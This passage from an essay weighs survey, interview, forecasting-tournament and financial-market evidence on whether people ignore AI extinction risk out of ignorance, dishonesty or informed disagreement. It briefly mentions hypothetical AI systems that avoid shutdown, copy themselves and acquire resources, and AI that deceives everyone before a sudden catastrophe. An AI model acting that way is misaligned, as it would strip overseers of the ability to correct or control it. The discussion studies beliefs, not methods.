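If the ignorance explanation is right, a clear warning should persuade people who haven't heard it before, but this method can't test that. Respondents compared messages with one another, so a message could come last and still be persuasive. They also didn't say whether they believed the warnings or had heard them before, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything.

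Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many people have therefore heard of the danger and say it worries them, but give it low priority.

The paper gives three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they take little interest in dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Only the second is a kind of ignorance. Avoiding thoughts of death would produce motivated beliefs, and a danger can seem remote even to someone who understands it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the first or third reason applies to AI. A simpler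 possible explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely and prefer to act on more likely harms.

### Interviews with AI researchers

AI researchers can judge the arguments about AI risk with more technical knowledge than the public, who may never have encountered them in detail. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so the sample is less likely than most to consist of people who were already worried.

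Gates presented the researchers with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Although 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so ignorance could have explained why some of them ignored AI risk. If it did, many should have accepted the arguments once they heard them.

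Researchers were split on both arguments. Some thought that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, that testing would catch dangerous systems, or that nobody would design a system with such incentives. These may be bad reasons, but the people who gave them had heard the argument and were answering it, which is closer to informed disagreement than to ignorance.

Some answers also seemed unconsidered. Thirty researchers said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it in the same conversation. The project's analysts checked four of these cases, and in each the researcher gave the date after saying "never". A few follow-up questions had apparently been enough to change their answers.

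*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months after their interviews, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. People new to AI safety may have been more affected, though the evidence for this was weak.

These numbers are impressive for a single conversation. But the follow-up question was "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?", and a yes could mean anything from a slight change to a complete one, in either direction. The interviewer also asked the follow-up question, so some researchers may have said yes to be polite. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds without the interview.

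Severin Field's experiment with reading passages did have a comparison group and found no clear effect, but it was too small to contradict Gates's findings. Reading a passage is also a much weaker treatment than a conversation in which someone answers the participant's objections.

### How long the changes last

Of these studies, only Gates's interviews included a later check on beliefs or behaviour.

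| Study | Later check | Evidence about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | None reported | A petition was among the measures, but the main article gives no result for it |
| Hou and colleagues | None | None |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | None | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | None | Respondents' own view of what would make them act |
| *Interviews* | After five to six months | 15% reported a new action at work |

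Research on other subjects suggests that most of the immediate changes would fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system moved people's opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first but only 1.9 points later. Human persuaders moved them by 7.3 points at first and had no detectable effect later. The AI system also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

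If the 6-point rise at Harvard faded at the same rate, less than one point would remain. The ignorance explanation predicts a more lasting change, because someone who has understood an argument should go on understanding it. But people forget arguments, so even a change that fades may have come from learning something.

### Informing and persuading

A text can raise concern without reducing ignorance. Soares wanted his audience to agree with him, and a skilled speaker on the other side might have left them less worried. If either speaker would have persuaded the same people, their new estimates depend on which one they heard and don't show what they would think if they knew more.

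The distinction between informing and persuading isn't always sharp, because facts can persuade people. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this with conspiracy theories. An AI system that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade them, reduced their belief by 11.6 points, about as much as a system instructed to persuade them. A system that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse.

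Hou and colleagues' main result is consistent with this. Describing AI in human terms had little or no effect on readers' opinions, whereas the articles about danger did change some of them. So the content of a warning may matter more than its wording.

But conspiracy theories are an easy case, because the facts usually count strongly against them. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about what future systems will be like, and no available fact settles that. A speaker can also mislead an audience using only true statements, by describing every alarming experiment and leaving out the reassuring ones.

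The Harvard results look more like persuasion. If the talk had only taught newcomers what the experts in the audience already knew, the two groups should have ended up with similar estimates. Instead, they started with similar estimates and the newcomers ended up higher. Kestin raised counterarguments, but Soares had the chance to answer them all. Only ten people in the audience described themselves as experts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

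*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses a method that could separate the two effects. It compares how people's opinions change after talking to an AI system with how they changed in deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of the public reads balanced material and discusses it. Suppose that people who deliberated about AI risk raised their average estimate from 5% to 8%, while a similar group who only heard a talk raised theirs from 5% to 20%. Ignorance could then account for about 3 points of the second group's 15-point rise, and the speaker's influence would account for the other 12. A stricter test would be for well-informed people on both sides to argue at length, as some forecasters have done.

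## Forecasts made for accuracy rewards, and how they turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has twice had worried experts and sceptical forecasters argue about AI risk for weeks or months. It has also collected forecasts of AI progress, and some of these have resolved.

Forecasting tournaments can test both common explanations for why people ignore AI risk. The organisers pay for accuracy, so a participant who skews a forecast to please colleagues may lose money. The audience is also other forecasters, who care about who turns out to be right. Participants have to read and answer opposing arguments, which should change the forecasts of people who hadn't seen those arguments, but not those of informed sceptics.

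### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 89 experts took part in the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who studied catastrophic risks in general. Participants competed in teams for cash prizes, and the rules rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

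For questions that wouldn't resolve in time, such as extinction by 2100, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to think carefully, each person's best guess at the others' answer is their own careful answer. But a worried forecaster who expects the others to be dismissive has an incentive to predict a low number. Participants gave their own estimates separately from these predictions, so the prizes gave them less reason to be honest about extinction than about AI's next test scores.

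Even paying forecasters for accuracy would do little to stop them from understating a risk they already think is small. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to their expected penalty. Someone who believes 30% and reports 20% adds 0.01, more than 100 times as much.

The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). For an AI catastrophe, which didn't have to kill everyone, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the difference was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much.

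The experts' 3% is close to the 5% that AI researchers gave in unpaid surveys. This suggests that survey respondents did not widely overstate the risk, but the evidence is weak because different people answered the surveys and the survey question also covered disempowerment.

The lack of agreement doesn't rule out ignorance either. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had forgotten that intelligent people could think recent AI was mostly hype, and was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. Another participant said team discussion dwindled as the tournament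 went on.

### Eighty hours of argument

The Institute designed its next study to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the Institute expected them to put the risk above 10%.

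The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Most of them also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

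They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Average at start | Average at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and only one because of a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The sceptics' arguments therefore seem to explain little of even this small change.

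If ignorance explained the sceptics' low estimates, learning more about the arguments should have raised them. Newcomers at the Harvard talk raised their estimates by 12 percentage points in about an hour, while the median sceptic here moved by 0.02 points in 80 hours. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The sceptics described the concerned group's case much as its members did, including the argument from instrumental convergence, and the concerned group also described the sceptics' case accurately. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement doesn't come from differences in information or a lack of exposure to other views.

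### Looking for evidence that would settle it

Another possible reason the groups disagreed was that they expected different things from AI in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once those years have passed. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that could happen by 2030 and might change people's minds. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions based on these suggestions, and about an hour on each of four others.

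The best question was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%.

The median pair, who appear in the report as Blake and Yael, show how little the answer would settle. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, leaving them 30.3 points apart. If it didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4%, and they would be 19.2 points apart. Together they gave the finding about a 22% chance, so their expected distance afterwards is

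0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The best question would therefore narrow the gap by only about 5%, mainly because Yael would become less worried if nothing happened.

Mathematics helps explain why the sceptics expected their estimates to move so little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises it to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal the present one. The sceptics would still respond to the evidence. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

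These conditional forecasts are also unreliable. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown meant starting new copies or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. People who read the question differently would give different answers even if they agreed about AI. Even people who think about AI risk for a living can answer an unfamiliar question without enough thought. The concerned group's median estimate of existential risk if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent an hour.

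### What they still disagreed about

The sceptics also expected AI to become powerful. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

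The sceptics thought that even if AI could do more than 95% of cognitive tasks, many important tasks would still need humans, much as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to improve more slowly than software. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

Both groups thought there was a substantial chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about when this might happen.

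| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in this period | 60% | 70% |

Nobody has shown skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and many participants called their own long-range forecasts speculative. But someone who had never thought about how AI could go wrong would be unlikely to give it a 30% chance of going wrong.

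Part of the disagreement was about how to reason when there is little evidence. Sceptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas concerned participants tended to list the things that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items with a 50% chance each, the first approach gives a 3% risk of extinction and the second gives 97%. Two people can therefore give every item the same odds and still reach very different estimates, because they assume different things about what happens by default.

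The sceptics also gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought history was a poor guide to something so new, though they thought the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived might be a useful precedent.

The two groups didn't trust each other's judgement much either. If several leading safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics would learn more from other superforecasters becoming worried. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was mostly because people expect those they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, but people may also want to stay close to their own group.

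Some sceptics who gave low estimates were still concerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The sceptics' low estimates alone therefore don't justify ignoring AI risk.

### Objections to the study

This is the best evidence so far for informed disagreement, but it shows only that some people can know the arguments well and still reject them, not how common such people are. The Institute chose the sceptics partly because they still gave low estimates in the tournament, so anyone the arguments had persuaded by then wasn't eligible. It found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. With only 11 people on each side, choosing one or two different participants could have changed the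 medians.

The sceptics' technical knowledge is also in doubt. One answered a question about computing costs by saying, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here." Another thought extinction risk depended on AI becoming sentient, which the usual arguments don't require, because a system could pursue a goal that harms people whether or not it feels anything. So some sceptics may have been able to repeat an argument without fully understanding it, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged.

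But more technical knowledge might not have closed the gap. Many of the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed also rejected the arguments, and much of the disagreement here was about history, institutions and which kinds of reasoning to trust.

The study is weaker evidence about dishonesty than the tournament was, because the Institute paid participants by the hour, not for accuracy. It had also recruited each of them to represent one side, which may have made switching awkward. Motivated belief is also possible, but the sceptics had less obvious reason to protect their belief than, say, someone whose job depends on AI being safe.

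### The AI forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI had improved faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
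|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them a 24.6% chance. The median superforecaster didn't expect a gold medal until 2035, and the median expert didn't expect one until 2030.

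If the four results were independent, the full set was about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But one burst of progress in language models could have produced all four. If we treat them as a single event and use each group's average forecast across the four, the ratio falls to about 2.5. The results are therefore a reason to trust the experts' picture of AI progress more, but perhaps only a little more.

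Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They underestimated some technologies and overestimated others, so a general reluctance to predict change can't explain all their errors. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

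The Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, including the risk of extinction. Someone who expected AI to win a mathematics medal in 2025 might still think it would be easy to control, while someone who expected slower progress might think any such system would be deadly once it arrived.

### The 2025 and 2026 panels

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has continued to collect forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. It plans to identify the most accurate panellists, which gives them some reason to try to be accurate.

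In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score an AI system would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

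The 33% score meant solving five problems out of 15, so the difference was less dramatic than it sounds. A commenter on the Institute's post pointed out that the previous four best systems had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. If GPT-5.2's true success rate had been 14%, it would have had about a 5% chance of solving five or more. The forecast was probably too low, but one test this small can't show by how much.

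In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast isn't wrong yet, but one more doubling by December would take the horizon to over six hours. METR has warned that its current tasks are too short to measure the strongest systems reliably, so the final figure may be uncertain.

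The experts' forecasts seem to assume that progress will slow down. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months, close to METR's estimate of the average pace since 2019. But the median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which implies doubling only about every three years after 2026. These medians come from separate questions, so they can't show what any one expert believed. Superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, and the public by 2037.

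Panellists do change their minds. The Institute asked them in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The sceptics of 2023 said that demonstrations would move them more than theories. These results fit that account, so some of the sceptics may have been waiting for evidence rather than resisting it.

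### Why the forecasts were too low

Dishonesty is an unlikely explanation for these errors. Hardly anyone would think less of a forecaster for predicting a high score on a programming test, and a forecaster whose prediction is too low loses money in a tournament or reputation on a panel.

Ignorance explains some of the low forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters did to the AI results that eventually occurred, and in 2026 the public expected the slowest progress. But the experts' forecasts were also too low, and in 2026 superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon to arrive two years earlier than experts did. Knowing more about AI therefore doesn't reliably make people expect faster progress.

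A poor model of progress is a better explanation. The 2026 panel already had the current time horizon, so its members had to judge how quickly it would grow. Someone can know what today's systems do, understand why people worry about their successors, and still misjudge how fast AI will improve. That is informed disagreement that proved mistaken, and more reading about AI risk might not have prevented it.

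Expecting slow progress was often sensible in the past. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. Neither man was being paid for accuracy in a tournament, so these failures are better evidence about bold public predictions than about forecasts made under such incentives. But a forecaster who remembered them had an honest reason to discount the next bold claim. Discounting such claims would have worked well for decades before it failed on the tests in the tournament.

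The record since 2022 doesn't show that the boldest forecasts are right either. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders describe when they warn of imminent superintelligence. Underestimating a test score by half is a reason to expect faster progress, but not a reason to accept a chief executive's date for superintelligence.

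A better test will come in 2030, when most of the 2023 study's questions and more of the tournament's resolve. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that experts did (99% divided by 91%), which would do little to settle the disagreement between the two groups.

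## Markets, bets and personal choices

People have much more at stake in their savings, debts and careers than in forecasting prizes. Someone who hides a worry about AI can still act on it in private, for example by trading bonds without telling anyone why. Someone who exaggerates a worry has no reason to lose money by acting on it. Comparing what people say about AI with what they do with their money therefore tests their sincerity.

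### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this test to the bond market. They argue that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe or an enormous boom save less, because savings are useless if nobody will be alive to spend them and less valuable if everyone will soon be rich. With less money to lend, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

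The standard formula, with the risk of extinction as a separate term, is

r = ρ + δ + θg.

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer a dollar's worth of goods now to the same goods next year.
- δ is the annual probability of extinction.
- g is the annual growth of what people consume.
- θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

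With ρ = 1%, θ = 1, g = 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. An extinction risk of 2% a year raises it to 5%, because lenders want compensation for the chance that they won't live to be repaid. If AI raised growth to 30% a year with no extinction risk, the rate would be 31%.

Actual rates were far lower. In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues noted that the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and that Britain had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4% the year before. They then calculated how much different forecasts should raise the 30-year rate, assuming that transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

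| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Chow and colleagues also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real interest rates have tended to come before fast growth. The data cover only a few decades, and the periods overlap. Other economists who used different measures of inflation or shorter-term rates have found a weak or even negative relationship.

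If investors had privately expected AI to transform the economy within ten years but had been too embarrassed to say so, their trades should have pushed interest rates up. The low rates of 2022 are evidence that this hidden belief was not widespread. They don't show whether investors had rejected the arguments or never heard them. But unlike a voter whose opinion makes no difference, investors had a good reason to look into the arguments, because anyone who foresaw a rise in rates could have profited. Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise would take about $1 trillion off the value of long-term US government bonds.

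The test is much weaker for extinction alone. Suppose every investor agreed with the median AI researcher that the risk is 5%, and that this risk was spread evenly over a century. Then δ would be about 0.05% a year, and the real rate would rise from 3% to 3.05%, too small a change to notice. In the model, raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so we couldn't tell from a high rate whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

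### Bond yields around new AI models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at how interest rates change when investors learn something about AI, rather than at whether rates are high or low. They studied US bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures.

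Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the interest-rate argument, signs of faster AI progress should have raised them. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier.

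To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found a significant result for the 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not for 30 (p = 0.132). The pattern is therefore only suggestive.

In the formula, the average fall means either that investors expected growth to be about 0.05 points a year lower, if θ = 2, or that they lowered δ by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for good news about AI to make people expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations:

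- Shareholders may gain from AI while other households expect to lose, so those households buy safe bonds.
- The gains may go to wealthy people, who save much of what they earn.
- AI may improve the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer.

The first explanation comes from the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If he is right, investors could expect a transformation even when rates are low, so the bond market is a poor test of what they believe.

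The type of model may matter too. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

These studies are evidence against the simplest version of the ignorance explanation, in which investors pay no attention to AI. But investors can follow every new model without ever considering that one might be dangerous, and the direction yields moved doesn't show whether they have considered it.

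### Real rates in 2026

Real interest rates have risen a lot since 2022. In November 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.9%, the highest at such an auction since 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). *US-Anleihen* (2026) put the 30-year real yield at 3.19% a few days later, about 1.6 points above its level at the end of 2022. In the model, real yields would rise by roughly that much if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 25% or 30% chance of arriving by 2043.

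There are more ordinary explanations, though. Inflation was 3.8%, and investors expected the US central bank to raise interest rates in December. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates. Higher expected inflation can't directly explain that part of the rise, but the central bank's response to inflation might. Real rates also rose by about two percentage points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were more likely causes than AI.

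So the rise in rates isn't good evidence that investors have come to expect transformative AI. Rates are still far lower than they would be if most investors believed the shortest timelines, unless something like Maresca's mechanism is holding them down.

### Why worried investors might not move prices

A market price depends on how much money is behind each opinion. Suppose that people who own 5% of all wealth put the risk of extinction at 2% a year, and everyone else puts it at zero. The wealth-weighted average is 0.1%, so the real interest rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Bond prices could therefore barely reflect a sincere belief that is common among AI researchers but rare among the rich.

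The worried minority could move prices further by betting with borrowed money, but they might go broke before other investors agreed with them. Chow and colleagues describe a fund that would gain about 162% if long-term rates rose by three points. By the same arithmetic, it would lose about 54% if rates first fell by one point. Managers who invest other people's money also worry about their reputations, as Scharfstein and Stein described, and betting on the end of the world would add to that worry.

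An investor who bets on rising rates also needs other investors to become worried before the catastrophe. If AI killed everyone without warning, the bet would never pay off. Chow and colleagues accept this, but point out that the problem arises only if the catastrophe is very sudden and the market is slow to notice the danger.

### Bets on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work because anyone who bets on it can't collect if they win. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes a bet the two men made in January 2017 that avoids this problem. Caplan, who thinks the danger is fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

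Caplan sees this mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. For the same reason, the bet reveals little about Yudkowsky's beliefs. If he could have borrowed $100 at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200. If the world ended first, he would owe nothing in either case. The loan would be better for him however likely he thought doom was. So a pessimist who accepts the bet must either lack cheap credit or have another motive. Yudkowsky's motive, as stated in the bet's terms, was to save the world by exploiting Caplan's perfect record of winning bets.

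In Caplan (2026), *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Greg Colbourn accepts $250 and promises to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. That is less than four years away, so he is in effect borrowing at a real rate of over 19% a year. Colbourn made a larger bet in 2024. The other side gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027.

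Colbourn said that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, but that he mainly wanted to fund PauseAI quickly and show that he was serious. The bets are therefore partly an expensive signal, and someone who privately thought the danger was negligible would be unlikely to pay so much for attention. They are better evidence of sincerity than a survey answer, though only about one man. Caplan says that nobody else had offered to take the bet since 2017. Most people can borrow more cheaply, so their reluctance is weak evidence of what they believe.

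Bets about economic growth avoid some of these problems because both sides expect to be alive when the bet is settled. Caplan has a 20-year bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether world output will change in an unprecedented way. According to Bet On It's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost over every previous 20-year period in history. His willingness to bet anyway suggests he believes his forecast. But if he wins because of an enormous boom, he will collect the money when he needs it least, so the number of people who take such bets may understate the number who expect a boom.

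### The challenge to bet against the stock market

The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly asked why people who fear AI don't bet on falling share prices. At a 2024 conference, several of them told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because the AI would deceive everyone. He replied in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that they were in effect predicting that their own arguments would never persuade investors, since otherwise prices should start to fall before the catastrophe.

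Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) suggests buying put options, which pay out when prices fall. It doesn't count shares that a worried person already owns, because someone can be wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on them. If markets price this sort of risk badly, it argues, that is all the more reason to buy the options.

The newsletter Slow Boring answers that its writer has heard mostly optimistic investment advice from people worried about AI safety. They recommended buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, taking a job at Anthropic for the stock, or buying options that pay out if the whole market soars. This is consistent with their fears if they expect AI to become extremely valuable before it becomes dangerous. For example, someone who expects shares to double over five years before a disaster should own shares for most of that time. If they spent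 2% of their savings on put options every year, they would lose about a tenth of those savings before the disaster began.

The two usual answers to the challenge, according to Strange Loop Canon, are "we bought Nvidia" and that nobody can trade on an unforeseeable event. Buying Nvidia shows that the buyer really expects AI to be powerful, but not that they think it is dangerous, since an enthusiast with no fears would buy the same shares. Not buying put options is equally hard to interpret, because people who exaggerate their fears, people who have never thought about finance and people who sincerely expect a boom first would all go without them.

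### The challenge to borrow

Borrowing is a better test because it can pay off even if market prices never reflect the danger. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year. Borrowing $10 at 100% interest would mean repaying $20 if they survive, or $10 on average, so they gain by borrowing at any lower rate. Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their own view seriously.

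Most people's estimates of extinction risk don't clearly give them a reason to borrow. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years is about 2.2% a year, which isn't enough to make a personal loan at 7% a year after inflation attractive to someone who wouldn't otherwise want one. The typical AI researcher's estimate of 5% makes even less difference. But a 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, and if someone claims to believe that, their lack of interest in the same loan needs some other explanation.

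They may have overstated the number, or given it without thinking about what follows from it. They may also care more about the world in which humanity survives, and not want to be bankrupt in it. Chow and colleagues suggest that worried people could borrow to fund AI safety work instead of parties. They also mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did act on the argument for betting against bonds, and wrote publicly that he had done so with 30-year US government bonds.

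### Saving, education and careers

Few people trade bonds, but nearly everyone makes choices about saving and education that depend on how long they expect to live. Chow and colleagues collected evidence that people change these choices when their risk of death changes. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. When researchers in another study there corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, those people invested more in crops and livestock. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

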